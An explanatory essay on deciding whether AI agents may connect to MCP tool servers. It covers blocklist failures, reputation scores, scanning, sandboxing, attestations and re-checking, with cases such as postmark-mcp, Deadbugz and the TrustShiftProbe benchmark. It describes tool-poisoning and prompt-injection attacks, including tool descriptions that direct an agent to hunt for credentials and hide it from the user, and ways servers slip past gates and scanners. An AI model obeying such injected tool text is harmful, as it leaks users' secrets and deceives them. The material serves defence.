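A gate that can't reach its blocklist can't determine whether a server is on it, and should record this differently from a successful lookup that finds no match. Software often treats the two the same way. Microsoft's draft specification requires every component to refuse when something goes wrong. Yet if OSV is unreachable, the component that looks up security flaws returns an empty result and logs an error. A gate that reads only the result would treat the package as having no known flaws. Waxell's gate has a similar weakness. It reads the names of connected servers from a field that other software must fill in, and if the field is missing, the gate allows everything.

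If a gate skips a check when the lookup fails, attackers may be able to get past it by making the lookup fail. The MCP Registry had a flaw of this kind, because it used to skip its ownership check when an image site refused its requests.

Metere's gate takes the opposite approach. It has to fetch a signed statement about each server, and it refuses the server if the fetch fails. In a more permissive version of the product, the gate logs a warning and connects anyway. This version could be useful for a few weeks while a company counts how many harmless servers the gate would have refused, but it offers no protection during that time.

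Under the cost formula, it is better to wait when a lookup fails. The failure usually means a delay, so B is the cost of the delay rather than the server's full value. In the earlier example, refusing a harmless server cost $1,000 and admitting a malicious one that looks up public data cost $9,000, which gave a limit of 10%. If waiting an hour costs $20, the limit for that hour is 20/9,020, or about 0.2%. A base rate of 2% is above that limit, so the gate should hold even this low-risk server.

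Holding a new server needn't stop the agent's other work. Similarly, if Claude Code has a saved copy of an organisation's central settings but can't confirm them, it leaves out the remote servers those settings provide and continues the session.

The cost of waiting grows during a long outage. After two days at $20 an hour, it reaches $960, and the limit is back to almost 10%. The gate could then use last night's copy of the blocklist for servers that only look up public data, and check them again once the connection returns. That copy lacks only the entries published since, but those may cover an attack in progress, so the gate should hold servers that can read mail or run code until the live lookup works.

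## Deciding about servers with no record

A blocklist misses a harmful server until someone identifies it, and a new server has no history on which to base a reputation score. If an honest developer and a thief each publish a server on the same day, the filter finds no match and no score for either, but it must still allow or refuse each connection.

### Malicious from the first version

OX Security's *Plug and Pray* study, published in November 2026, suggests that many harmful servers are malicious from the start. OX analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October, including npm and PyPI packages, MCP servers and agent skills. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 82% of the MCP servers were malicious in the first version that OX observed. A gate that flags suspicious changes between versions would have had no clean version of these servers to use for comparison.

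The 82% must be a share of the servers that OX flagged, since nobody claims that four fifths of all MCP servers are malicious. The magazine doesn't say how many servers OX flagged or how many of those a person confirmed. The first version OX observed may not be the first one published, so a server that turned malicious before OX first saw it would count as malicious from the start. Servers that turn malicious later wouldn't be among the flagged servers at all. Both effects make 82% too high an estimate of the share of harmful servers that were harmful from the start. But even if the true share were 60%, most harmful servers would never have had a good record.

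OX also found a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages, and 67% of the servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where outsiders can't check the code. The magazine doesn't make clear whether these are shares of the flagged servers or of all the servers in the study, which a gate's operator would need to know before using them. If 30% of flagged servers have no identifiable owner, a missing owner is evidence of malice only if the share among all servers is lower. If that share were 5%, for example, a server with no identifiable owner would be about six times as likely to be malicious as the average server.

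### Servers that nobody has measured

Few servers have a record of how they behave when called. Kumar, who made Dominion Observatory, counted 22,561 servers after removing duplicates. About 0.5% of them, or roughly 113, had runtime data from an independent observer. Dominion's October 2026 listing gives a figure of about 0.7%.

Kumar also offers sample code that checks a server's score before each call. It refuses servers that score below 70, but admits those that Dominion hasn't indexed and those it has indexed but has no call data for. A comment next to the rule for unindexed servers reads "allow but log", but the function doesn't log anything. It would also admit a server if Dominion returned an error message in the expected format without a score.

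Most of the servers Dominion can measure score in the low 40s, so the sample code would refuse most servers that have a record and admit the 99.5% that have none. An operator whose server scored 42 could get it admitted by moving it to a new address.

Admitting unmeasured servers is reasonable if the worst they can do is fail, because a failed call does little harm. Kumar is right to show them as "unrated" instead of inventing a number. But the code is a poor model for a filter meant to keep out malicious servers.

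### Ten thousand servers at the gate

Suppose 10,000 servers reach a gate and 200 of them are malicious. The blocklist blocks 60 of the malicious servers and no harmless ones. Of the remaining servers, 20% of the malicious ones and 40% of the harmless ones have reputation scores. The gate's score threshold blocks 75% of the scored malicious servers and 10% of the scored harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless |
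|---|---|---|
| On the blocklist | 60 | 0 |
| Scored and refused | 21 | 392 |
| Scored and admitted | 7 | 3,528 |
| No score | 112 | 5,880 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 |

If the gate admits unknown servers, it lets in 119 malicious ones, 112 of them unscored. Refusing unknown servers cuts that number to 7 but blocks 6,272 of the 9,800 harmless servers (64%).

Suppose the company buys a better blocklist that covers 60% of malicious servers instead of 30%. A gate that admits unknown servers would then let in 68 malicious ones (64 of them unscored), down from 119. That is still almost ten times as many as the gate let in when it used the original blocklist and refused unknown servers. Improving the score's accuracy would help even less. Even if the score stopped every malicious server the original blocklist covered, a gate that admits unknown servers would still let in 112.

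Refusing unknown servers is less attractive when fewer servers have scores. If only 0.5% of the 9,800 harmless servers had scores, as in Dominion's first count, this policy would admit about 44 of them, in effect a short allowlist that nobody had chosen.

A company can also set different policies for different tools. In the example, 112 of the 5,992 unknown servers are malicious, a risk of 1.9%. The earlier cost calculation gave a limit of 10% for a server that only looks up public data and 1% for one that can read company mail, so the gate should admit the first and refuse the second. The better blocklist lowers the risk to 1.1%, which is still just above the 1% limit, so neither decision changes.

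### Six alternatives

A gate can do more with an unknown server than admit it fully or turn it away for good.

| Option | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse it unless it is on an allowlist | Staff wait for approval or do without | Staff run the server outside the gate |
| Wait a set number of days | New tools and security repairs arrive late | Nobody examines the server in the meantime |
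| Have a person review it | Skilled work for every release | The reviewer misses something or can't see the code |
| Scan it automatically | Time spent on false alarms | The scanner misses hidden instructions |
| Admit it with few tools, in isolation | Setup work and a less useful server | The server misuses the access it has |
| Require a signed attestation | Most public servers don't have one | The signer vouches for a bad server |

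These options work better together. For example, a company could scan every unknown server, isolate those that pass, and have someone review the few that need access to private data.

### Allowlists and human review

With an allowlist, a malicious new server gets in only if an approver makes a mistake. How much the list hinders employees depends on how quickly someone answers requests for servers that aren't on it. No company wants all 9,800 harmless servers in the example, and an allowlist of thirty could meet nearly all of a company's needs. But if each new request takes a month, employees have a good reason to run the server on a machine that the gate doesn't cover.

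The US National Security Agency published guidance on MCP security on 20 May 2026. According to CYFIRMA's summary, the guidance lists weak authentication, missing audit trails, insufficient approval controls and injected instructions as risks in companies' current systems. The summary doesn't give a rule for servers with no record. An allowlist with named approvers and a log of their decisions would at least address the insufficient approval controls and missing audit trails.

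Whether a review is worth its cost depends on what the server can reach. In the earlier cost example, refusing a useful server cost $1,000, and a malicious server that could read company mail might do $99,000 of harm. At a risk of 1.9%, admitting such a server without a review costs about $1,900 on average, and refusing it costs about $980. A review that was always right would be worth up to about $980. A server that only looks up public data might do $9,000 of harm, so admitting it without a review costs about $170 on average, and a perfect review is worth no more than that. Real reviews are worth less because reviewers miss things.

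A reviewer should read the tool descriptions as well as the code, and try the tools. Island's *Your AI can be given secret instructions in plain English* reports that 0.8% of servers return output with control codes that can deceive a person reading it in a terminal. These codes can hide text, clear the screen or change where a link leads. A reviewer should therefore save the output and inspect the raw text.

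The reviewer can often test only a remote server's behaviour, and she can't rule out that it will behave differently for other customers.

### Waiting for someone else to find the problem

A gate could refuse any release less than, say, seven days old. This takes little effort and would have avoided the short-lived malicious release of LiteLLM. If OSV classifies most malicious packages within three days, as Douglas claims, a week is long enough for many entries to reach the blocklist.

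Waiting to use a new server helps only if someone examines its software in the meantime. An obscure server may be no better understood after a month than on its first day. A PyPI package that stole Amazon cloud credentials went unnoticed for more than three years.

An attacker can also get through a waiting period by publishing a harmless server and adding malware in a later update. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied AI skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of malicious skills reached 1.7 million downloads. The waiting period therefore has to restart with every release, rather than apply only when a name first appears.

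The waiting period also has to cover a server's dependencies, the other packages it needs to run. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a server in the lab of the security company Corelight that an administrator had configured to run one fixed release. Over five weeks it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, and 23 of its 69 packages changed version. For one community server, the launcher ignored the project's lock file, which lists exact versions and their hashes, and fetched whatever versions the server's declared requirements allowed. A company could wait a month before admitting a server like this and still run a dependency published an hour ago.

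Corelight reviewed 35 MCP servers and found that the recommended installation for 23 of them would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every launch, installation or image build. To freeze the packages of five servers, it then installed each server once from a lock file and started it directly. These servers started 457 times over the next two weeks, and their packages never changed.

Freezing or delaying updates also delays repairs. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, including some important for security. A gate with a waiting period therefore needs an exception for urgent repairs. Someone should verify that the release fixes a published flaw, because an attacker could call a malicious release an urgent repair.

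### Scanning

Automatic scans are practical to run on every unknown server, but they can miss a lot. Help Net Security's *When trusted AI connections turn hostile* (2025) reports a test from the study *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), in which researchers ran two open-source scanners on 120 malicious servers they had generated. One scanner found four of them. The other found most of the servers with obviously malicious code or configuration, but it missed deceptive text, fake metadata and subtle manipulation in prompts and outputs.

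When a server has no record, its text matters at least as much as its code. Of the MCP servers that OX flagged in its *Plug and Pray* study, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, which is text intended to give the agent instructions. Only 16% ran code during installation or import, which many package scanners look for.

Passing several scans may not be much better than passing one. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* describes TrojanPony, a campaign that copies well-known agent skills and installs a password stealer on Windows. One infected skill was still in a public directory when researchers found it, and all three automated services that had checked it had passed it. The malware starts a genuine, digitally signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, and the updater then loads a malicious library from the same folder. Scanners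 that trust the signed program could all miss the malicious library.

*I scanned 2,386 MCP packages on npm*, an article promoting a scanner called PanGuard, reports more encouraging figures, with 99.4% precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and 39.9% recall (the share of malicious packages that the scanner catches). These are the promoter's own figures, and the precision depends on how many malicious packages were in the test.

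If half of the test packages were malicious, the scanner raised a false alarm on about 0.24% of the harmless ones. Among the 5,992 unknown servers in the example, it would catch 45 of the 112 malicious servers and flag 14 harmless ones, so its precision would fall to 76%, which is still very good. The 67 malicious servers it would miss are a bigger problem. Passing the scan would lower a server's risk of being malicious from 1.9% to 1.1%, which is still too high for access to company mail.

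Scanners that use language models can produce many more false alarms. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* describes a sweep of about 19,000 MCP servers in which an AI agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second agent removed obvious errors and kept just over 15,000. An agent using a different model then checked a random sample of 2,287 and accepted only 438, or 19%, which people reviewed by hand. If it accepted the same share of all 15,000, people would have about 2,900 reports to review. The sweep also looked for security flaws, not malice.

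### Testing a server with invented calls

A gate can also try a server's tools before giving it any real data. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MCPShield*, describe software that does this in three stages:

1. Before the first real call, a language model reads each tool's description and writes test calls with invented data. It judges whether each result fits the description. If too many don't, the software rejects the server. Otherwise, the model considers all the results together and decides whether to trust the server.
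2. During real calls, the server runs under a guard that permits only certain files and network addresses. The guard blocks anything else and records what the server does.
3. After a number of calls, the model compares the server's recent behaviour with its earlier behaviour.

The researchers tested the software on 76 malicious servers with six language models. Agents withstood an average of 10.05% of the attacks without the software and 95.30% with it.

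The test calls alone were much less effective against servers that behave well at first and turn malicious later, stopping between 2% and 55% of these attacks, depending on the model. The guard and the later comparisons had to catch the rest. A company that screened servers with only this first stage shouldn't expect a rate close to 95%.

False alarms also varied with the model. GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 2.35% of harmless servers on average, and Qwen3-235B flagged 29.41%. Qwen3-235B's rate contradicts Zhou and colleagues' claim in their abstract that the software avoids false positives. Most of the reported rates are multiples of 5.88%, or averages of such multiples, which suggests that the test used only about 17 harmless servers. The rates are therefore very uncertain.

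The false-alarm rate averaged 11.6% across the six models. If the software performed at its average rates on the unknown servers in the example, it would stop 107 of the 112 malicious ones and wrongly flag about 680 of the 5,880 harmless ones. It would flag about 140 harmless servers at GPT-4o-mini's false-alarm rate and about 1,730 at Qwen3-235B's.

The experiment covered only servers that users run themselves, because the guard has to monitor which files a server opens and which addresses it contacts. It can't monitor either on remote servers, and Zhou and colleagues leave better support for them to future work. Each test call also carries a flag marking it as a test, which could help a malicious server recognise it.

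The tests took more computation than a simple lookup, using roughly 10 to 100 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the server normally does. A company that will use a server every day can easily accept this, but it is a lot for a server that an agent needs once.

### Limited access in isolation

A company can also admit an unknown server but limit the damage it can do. OX Security recommends running MCP services in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the system. It also advises against giving a server full disk access or letting it run commands unless its function requires this.

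In the example, harmless unknown servers outnumber malicious ones by 52.5 to 1. If refusing a useful server costs the company $1,000, admitting unknown servers saves money once restrictions reduce the possible harm from a malicious one to less than $52,500.

For a local server, the company can enforce the limits on its own machine. It can give the server copies of the files it needs, a short list of permitted network addresses and no passwords. It can't confine a remote server this way, but it can limit what the agent sends to it. Text from either kind of server can still steer the model, so the agent should use an unknown server in a separate session that has no tools for sending mail or running commands.

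Isolation makes some servers useless. A mail assistant, for example, has to read mail. Isolation also produces limited evidence, because successful calls show that a server is reliable but not that its operator is honest. The gate therefore shouldn't widen a server's access automatically after a certain number of successful calls.

### Signed attestations

An attestation is a signed statement about a server or a package. In Metere's proposal, a server publishes a short document that names the server, its publisher and version, and the most sensitive level of data it may handle. Before the agent calls any tool, the host checks that:

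- the signature is valid and belongs to a signer that the host already trusts;
- the signer's key hasn't expired, and the signer has authority to approve servers at this level;
- the level is high enough for the task;
- the server's address is on the document's list, if it has one.

Metere tested the gate with forged documents and with tool names that a language model had invented to get around the list of permitted tools. The gate rejected all 14,378 distinct documents and all 27,025 distinct names. These rejections were expected, because the model couldn't produce a valid signature without a trusted signer's key, and any name that differed from a permitted one would fail. The tests do check that the software applies its rules correctly, and an earlier round found a weakness in how it tied a document to an address.

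They don't test whether signers judge servers well. The signed document contains no hash of the server's code or tool definitions, so an operator can change both without invalidating the document. There is no way yet to revoke a single document, although a signer's key can have an expiry date.

The main limitation for now is that public servers don't publish these documents. Metere's own gate connects to Google's Gmail server through an exception, using a description of the server that Enclawed itself signed. A company that required the document from every server would refuse almost all of them, and a new developer would still have to persuade a trusted signer to vouch for her.

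Software packages have a more established form of attestation called provenance, which records the source code and build process that produced a release. SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* says that npm made provenance generally available in October 2023 and that the agent ecosystem has no such controls. The second claim is overstated, since a local MCP server published as an npm package can use npm's provenance.

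Provenance doesn't show that code is safe. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes a compromised release that had valid npm provenance but stole cloud credentials and spread to other packages. The publishing system can also be vulnerable. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports a flaw in npm's Trusted Publishing that exposed more than 1,500 packages with 10 million downloads. It is reasonable to block a release whose provenance is missing or wrong if earlier releases had it, but valid provenance shouldn't be enough to admit an unknown server.

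### Cheap names and honest newcomers

All of these options treat a newcomer worse than an established server. Friedman and Resnick explain why this is hard to avoid in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). If people can change their names easily, someone with a bad reputation can discard it and return as a newcomer. A community that trusts newcomers as much as established members therefore can't punish anyone by lowering their reputation.

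Let G be what an operator gains from one attack, c the price of a new name, and D what she loses by being treated as a newcomer again. If the only penalty is that she has to start over, an attack doesn't pay when

G < c + D.

Suppose an operator could steal data worth $2,000 and a new domain costs $12. If new servers get full access immediately, the operator loses no business while waiting (D is zero), and the attack is profitable. If new servers get only limited access for six months, and this costs the operator $400 a month in lost business, D is $2,400 and the attack loses money. An honest operator loses the $2,400 only once, but a dishonest one loses it again each time they start over with a new domain after an attack.

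Friedman and Resnick say newcomers "pay dues" when others treat them worse until they build a good record. In their model, people meet at random, can change names freely and occasionally make mistakes. They prove that no other arrangement can sustain much more cooperation than one in which newcomers pay dues, so some unfairness to honest newcomers is unavoidable as long as names are easy to change.

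The argument has limits for tool servers. An operator who can steal $50,000 at once won't be deterred by losing $2,400. The dues also have to be a real burden for each name. If the gate only requires a server to be six months old, an attacker can register a hundred names today and use them next spring. In practice, attackers can get names easily. Researchers had counted 487 public repositories with TrojanPony's malware by 26 November, according to ID.nl. Twenty of them belonged to a legitimate developer whose access token the attackers had stolen, so the attackers didn't need a new name for those.

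Friedman and Resnick also consider charging an entry fee for names, which would let a community trust newcomers sooner but would exclude people who can't afford it. Many MCP servers are free, and a hobbyist who earns nothing from hers is unlikely to pay a $2,000 deposit. Alternatively, each person could be given a single name that they can't replace. Someone would have to check that nobody gets two, and a thief could still use a stolen account.

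A strict gate mainly hurts harmless new servers. In the example, refusing unknown servers blocks 5,880 harmless ones for having no score, 15 times as many as the threshold blocks for scoring badly. If every gate did this, a new server could never earn a score based on its calls, because no one would call it. Established servers would keep their users even if a new server was better or their own developers had stopped maintaining them.

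Limited access gives newcomers a way out of this, because servers admitted only for public data can at least show that they work. A developer who wants more access sooner can make her server easy to check by publishing it as a package that reviewers can open, supplying a lock file and requesting only the permissions the server needs. Companies could also share their reviews so that she doesn't have to persuade each one separately.

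## Checking admitted servers again

The check that admits a server covers one release, one set of tool descriptions and one owner, using the evidence available that day. Any of these can change the next day. Unless something triggers another check, an approved server may run for years after passing only one.

### postmark-mcp, September 2025

postmark-mcp was an npm package that let agents send email through a service called Postmark. Its publisher had copied the code of Postmark's own MCP server from GitHub. Koi Security, the company that exposed the package, found that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line, which sent a blind copy of every email to an address at a domain that Koi linked to the developer.

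The fifteen clean versions of postmark-mcp covered only about two days, whereas Koi writes of tools that stay legitimate for months before they turn malicious. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first release to 15 September and the last, 1.0.18, to 17 September.

The last column of the table is a reconstruction, based on how scores that count successful calls work.

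| Date in 2025 | Event | OSV lookup for the newest release | Score from past calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September | Version 1.0.0 appears on npm | No match | No evidence yet |
| 15 to 17 September | Clean releases up to 1.0.15 | No match | Good, from two days of calls at most |
| 17 September | Version 1.0.16 starts copying emails | No match | Still good, because the emails arrive |
| By 25 September | Koi exposes the package and the developer deletes it | No match | Still good |
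| 26 September | OSV publishes an entry for 1.0.16 and later | Match | Still good, unless the score also uses OSV |

In the code that Snyk published, the server returned a success message and a message number after each email, exactly as it would have without the extra line, so the score wouldn't have fallen.

OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) appeared about nine days after the first bad release. By then npm no longer offered the package, so the entry was mainly useful for finding existing installations. Koi points out that these kept sending blind copies of emails after the package disappeared from npm. A company that checked OSV only when it admitted the server would never have seen the entry.

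A seven-day waiting period wouldn't have been long enough either, because it would have let version 1.0.16 through on 24 September, a day before Snyk's article.

Postmark states that it had never published its MCP server on npm, so a gate that accepted only publishers named in Postmark's documentation would have refused the package on its first day, at version 1.0.0. Less careful checks of the publisher would have let it through, because the developer had genuine projects on GitHub and the copied code still named its original author, whom Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* identifies as a Postmark employee.

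The lists also differed on the clean releases. OSV's entry starts at 1.0.16, but the security company ReversingLabs marked version 1.0.9 as malware too. No one has reported that 1.0.9 stole anything, but refusing it is still the better policy because nobody should trust that publisher's next update.

Nobody knows how much email the developer collected. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package, assuming that a fifth of its 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 downloads in total.

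### Changes that a version number doesn't show

postmark-mcp at least had a new version number on npm when it turned malicious. The server itself was no help. The package file that Snyk reproduced from release 1.0.18 gives the version as 1.0.14, and the running program introduces itself to the host as 1.0.0. A gate should therefore take the version from the package registry and hash the download, and ignore the number that the server reports.

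Other servers can turn malicious without any new release. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), an account from Pillar Security, describes a server that offered to format and summarise text. After a few ordinary calls, it returned new tool descriptions that directed the agent to look for login keys and cloud credentials, and to hide this from the user. The malicious text had been in the server's code from the start, so a hash of the code would not have changed. A reviewer could have found it by reading the code, but not by trying the tools only a couple of times.

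The server counted calls separately for each client. A company scanner that connected once a week to compare tool descriptions would probably make too few calls to receive the malicious ones. The host or a proxy has to compare the descriptions on the agent's own connection, every time the server sends them.

Deadbugz may not have harmed anyone. One GitHub account sent 23 requests to add the server to other people's projects, all within 74 minutes on 10 August 2026. None of the projects had merged a request through GitHub when Pillar reviewed them.

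Dependencies can change too. The pinned server in Corelight's lab ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, all under the same version number. According to Help Net Security, the packages that changed included its cryptography library and the MCP development kit. An assistant in the lab started one server 162 times in a week. Most of these launches reused a saved copy, but the computer still held 19 separately built copies of the same release, about one for every two days. The MCP servers on that computer connected to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall, and malicious code in a dependency would have had the same access.

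Attackers have already reached MCP servers by this route. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* describes an attack that put malicious code into 18 npm packages, including the widely used debug and chalk. MCP's official TypeScript kit depends indirectly on the compromised packages, so developers could install them without choosing them. In June 2026, a worm on PyPI infected packages with MCP-related names and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants.

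### TrustShiftProbe's false results

A server can also start returning false results without changing its tool descriptions. Rostamzadeh and colleagues built the benchmark TrustShiftProbe to test agents against such servers. Each test server returns correct results for a certain number of calls, then alters them. The benchmark includes nine kinds of alteration, such as returning an empty list, reporting that an item in stock is out of stock, or supplying genuine data about the wrong company.

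The benchmark has 360 tasks, ten for each kind of alteration in each of four fields: finance, navigation, web browsing and code repositories. An agent can make up to 15 tool calls per task. An attack generally counts as successful if the agent's final answer repeats the false value without flagging the manipulation. Sessions in which the agent never received an altered result don't count.

The researchers tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.5 Flash. On average, 69.5% of attacks succeeded. The success rate was lowest against GPT-5, at 60.2%, and highest against GPT-4.1, at 74.1%. Genuine data about the wrong entity fooled the agents 90.6% of the time, but when a server suddenly tried to get secrets unrelated to its job, it succeeded at most 11.4% of the time with any model.

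Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that a server's honest calls make an agent less wary of later false ones. Their results don't establish this, because they didn't test servers that return false data from the first call, and they leave experiments on the timing of the switch to future work. An agent might believe a false share price just as readily on its first call. Either way, the honest phase is a problem for a gate because it lets a server pass any test that ends before the switch.

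Their proposed defence, SHIELD, sits between the host and the server and learns from the early calls what normal replies look like. It works in three stages:

1. It looks for suspicious or missing fields and for replies that are unexpectedly empty. This takes less than 0.1 milliseconds.
2. It compares numbers, fields and record counts with those in earlier replies. This takes milliseconds and needs no language model.
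3. It asks a language model whether the reply is plausible, given an earlier reply and the task. This costs one model call for each reply that reaches this stage.

In the main results, which rely on the first two stages, attack success fell from 69.5% to 42.7%. The rate fell from 73.8% to 28.9% in finance, but only from 70.0% to 64.7% for code repositories, perhaps because their long, varied replies make a small change hard to notice. Data about the wrong entity still fooled agents 74.0% of the time, since nothing in such a reply looks unusual. A patient attacker could also change a tool's results so gradually that no single step stands out.

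SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest calls. If these errors were independent, a session of 15 honest calls would have a 70% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.923¹⁵). The errors may cluster on a few kinds of server, which would lower the figure for the rest. Even so, banning each server after one alarm would soon leave few servers. SHIELD blocks only the suspicious reply, and a company could examine a server after repeated alarms.

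A gate that watches only one thing would miss most of these changes:

| Case | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Release number on npm and package hash | Tool descriptions and success messages |
| Deadbugz | Tool descriptions, after a few calls | The server's code and address |
| Corelight's server | Dependencies | The server's own release |
| TrustShiftProbe's test servers | Results, after several calls | Tool descriptions |

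### A slow average and a late list

Suppose a server has a record of 98 good calls and 2 bad ones, and its next 5 calls are all bad. The beta formula, which adds one imaginary good call and one imaginary bad call to the record, gives

before: (98 + 1) / (98 + 2 + 2) = 99/102 ≈ 0.97

after: (98 + 1) / (98 + 7 + 2) = 99/107 ≈ 0.93.

A gate that requires a score of 0.80 would still admit this server. Its score would fall below that limit only after 22 bad calls in a row. For a newer server with 8 good calls and no bad ones, the same 5 bad calls would lower the score from 0.90 to 0.60. A long record makes the score a better estimate of a server's usual conduct, but slower to reflect a change in that conduct. If the first server had a record of 10,000 calls with the same share of failures, 5 more bad ones would lower its score by about 0.0005.

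A forgetting factor speeds this up. With a factor of 0.9, assuming the first two bad calls happened long ago, the score would fall from about 0.92 to 0.58. The gate can also check for runs of failures separately from the average. If 3% of calls fail independently, the chance that five given calls all fail is about 1 in 40 million. A crashed database would also produce such a run, so a run is a reason to inspect the server but doesn't prove an attack.

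All of this assumes that the host can recognise a bad call. If the server delivered five emails but also leaked them, and the host didn't notice the leak, the score would rise from 0.971 to 0.972.

A blocklist entry works at once, however good the server's record is, but someone must first discover the harm and publish the entry. For postmark-mcp, that took about nine days. Koi guesses that an organisation might send 10 to 50 emails a day through such a server, so an organisation that installed version 1.0.16 on its first day could have leaked 90 to 450 emails before OSV listed the package.

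### What should trigger a new check

A company needs an inventory of admitted servers, with the identifiers, dates and fingerprints that the gate saved at admission. The gate can then respond to these events:

| Event | How the gate notices | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| New release | The version or hash differs from the record | Keep running the old release and check the new one as if it were a new server |
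| Changed dependency | The installed packages differ from the lock file | Refuse to start the server until someone accepts the change |
| Changed tool description | The fingerprint differs on the agent's own connection | Keep the new text from the model until someone approves it |
| New owner | The publisher's account or the domain's registration date has changed | Discard the old score and treat the server as unknown |
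| New blocklist entry | A job compares every list update with the inventory | Cut the server off, including in open sessions |
| Expired approval | The date in the record has passed | Repeat the full admission check |

The security company Bishop Fox likewise advises companies to pin community packages and review them again before upgrading. When a tool's description changes, Fogel recommends that the host show the user the change and require new approval before the tool can influence sensitive actions.

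Updates from honest developers will set off many of these checks. Version 2.1.0 of the genuine Postmark server labelled all 24 tools to show, for example, which ones can delete things. Any fingerprint that covered the labels would have changed. A reviewer who has to reread all 24 definitions will probably start approving updates without reading them, but she can review an update like this in a few minutes if the gate shows her only the differences.

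Preventing changes to dependencies is easier than reviewing them. Dependency changes in Corelight's server would have triggered a review every two or three days. Installing from a lock file avoids this, but someone then has to watch for security fixes. James Lagermann, who made the Corelight finding, has the MCP servers he maintains checked every night for known flaws, and any server with one gets an update the next morning.

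The comparison with the blocklist should run at least daily, and more often for servers with access to private data.

Cisco says that "stale trust is worse than none." An expiry date on a server's approval is a backstop for changes that nothing else detects, including changes in the company using the server. The employee who needed the server may have left, or it may now have access that nobody considered at the first review.

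If a server turns malicious at a random time and only the scheduled review can catch it, the harm lasts for half the interval on average, or three months with a six-month expiry. Shorter intervals take more work. A company with 40 servers would do 80 reviews a year at six-month intervals and 480 at monthly ones. If it did monthly reviews of the five servers that can read mail and reviewed the other 35 every six months, it would do 130 a year.

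An approval also shouldn't suppress warnings while it lasts. In Cisco's product, an approved server bypasses the blocking rules. The scanner still runs, but alerts about the server get lower priority. This reduces false alarms about approved servers but delays the response when one turns malicious. At the least, a new blocklist entry should override any approval.

### Servers in open sessions

Blocking a server may not stop an agent that is already connected to it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks its lists again when a user reconnects a server or turns a disabled one back on. Anthropic's description doesn't include a check before each tool call, so a session that connected to a server at nine probably keeps the connection if an administrator adds that server to the denylist at noon. The user might learn of the block only when she tries to reconnect and gets an error.

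Servers that the organisation provides through its central settings are easier to withdraw, because interactive sessions drop them automatically. Someone still has to find and stop any non-interactive runs, which deserve attention first because nobody is watching what the agent does. Claude Code can log which servers and tools people use, but the organisation has to turn logging on beforehand.

For other servers, the safest course is to end every session that might have the connection open. The company can also act outside the host by blocking a remote server's address at the firewall, or stopping a local server's process and uninstalling it.

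Network blocks don't always stop stolen data from getting out. Snyk advised companies to block the domain that received the stolen emails from postmark-mcp, but the code shows that the server sent each email through Postmark's own service, with the thief's address in the blind-copy field. Postmark's computers delivered the copy, so a block at the company's firewall wouldn't have stopped it. Revoking the server's Postmark access token would have stopped the copies, even from laptops that the administrator had forgotten about.

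### Data and credentials already handed over

Cutting off a server doesn't recover what its operator has already received. After the company finds a malicious server in its inventory, it should work through these steps:

1. **Revoke the server's credentials.** The company should issue replacements only after it has removed the server. postmark-mcp read its token from a setting on the user's computer, so an administrator who put a new token there too early would have restarted the leak.
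2. **Disconnect the server and save the logs.** Fogel advises saving the client's logs before any cleanup, because they may show when the tool descriptions changed and what the agent did next.
3. **Work out the period of exposure.** It starts when the harmful version first ran, which may be long before the blocklist entry appeared. If nobody can establish that date, the company should count from the day it first admitted the server.
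4. **Replace secrets that passed through the server.** For postmark-mcp, these included any passwords, keys and reset links in the emails or their attachments. The mail logs would show which messages had a blind copy.
5. **Check the publisher's other software.** The npm account behind postmark-mcp had 31 other packages, and Snyk suggested removing those as well.

How many secrets to replace depends on how the attack worked. Snyk told everyone who had used postmark-mcp since mid-September to assume their data was exposed, which is reasonable because the malicious versions copied every email. For Deadbugz, Fogel recommends investigating credential access only where there is local evidence of it. That server could get credentials only if the agent followed its instructions, and the logs may show that the agent didn't.

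Removing a server that has returned false results, such as wrong figures, doesn't correct the reports that agents wrote from them, so someone has to trace and recheck that work. The server's text also remains in any conversation that used the server, where it can still influence the model, so the user should start a new session instead of continuing the old one without the server.
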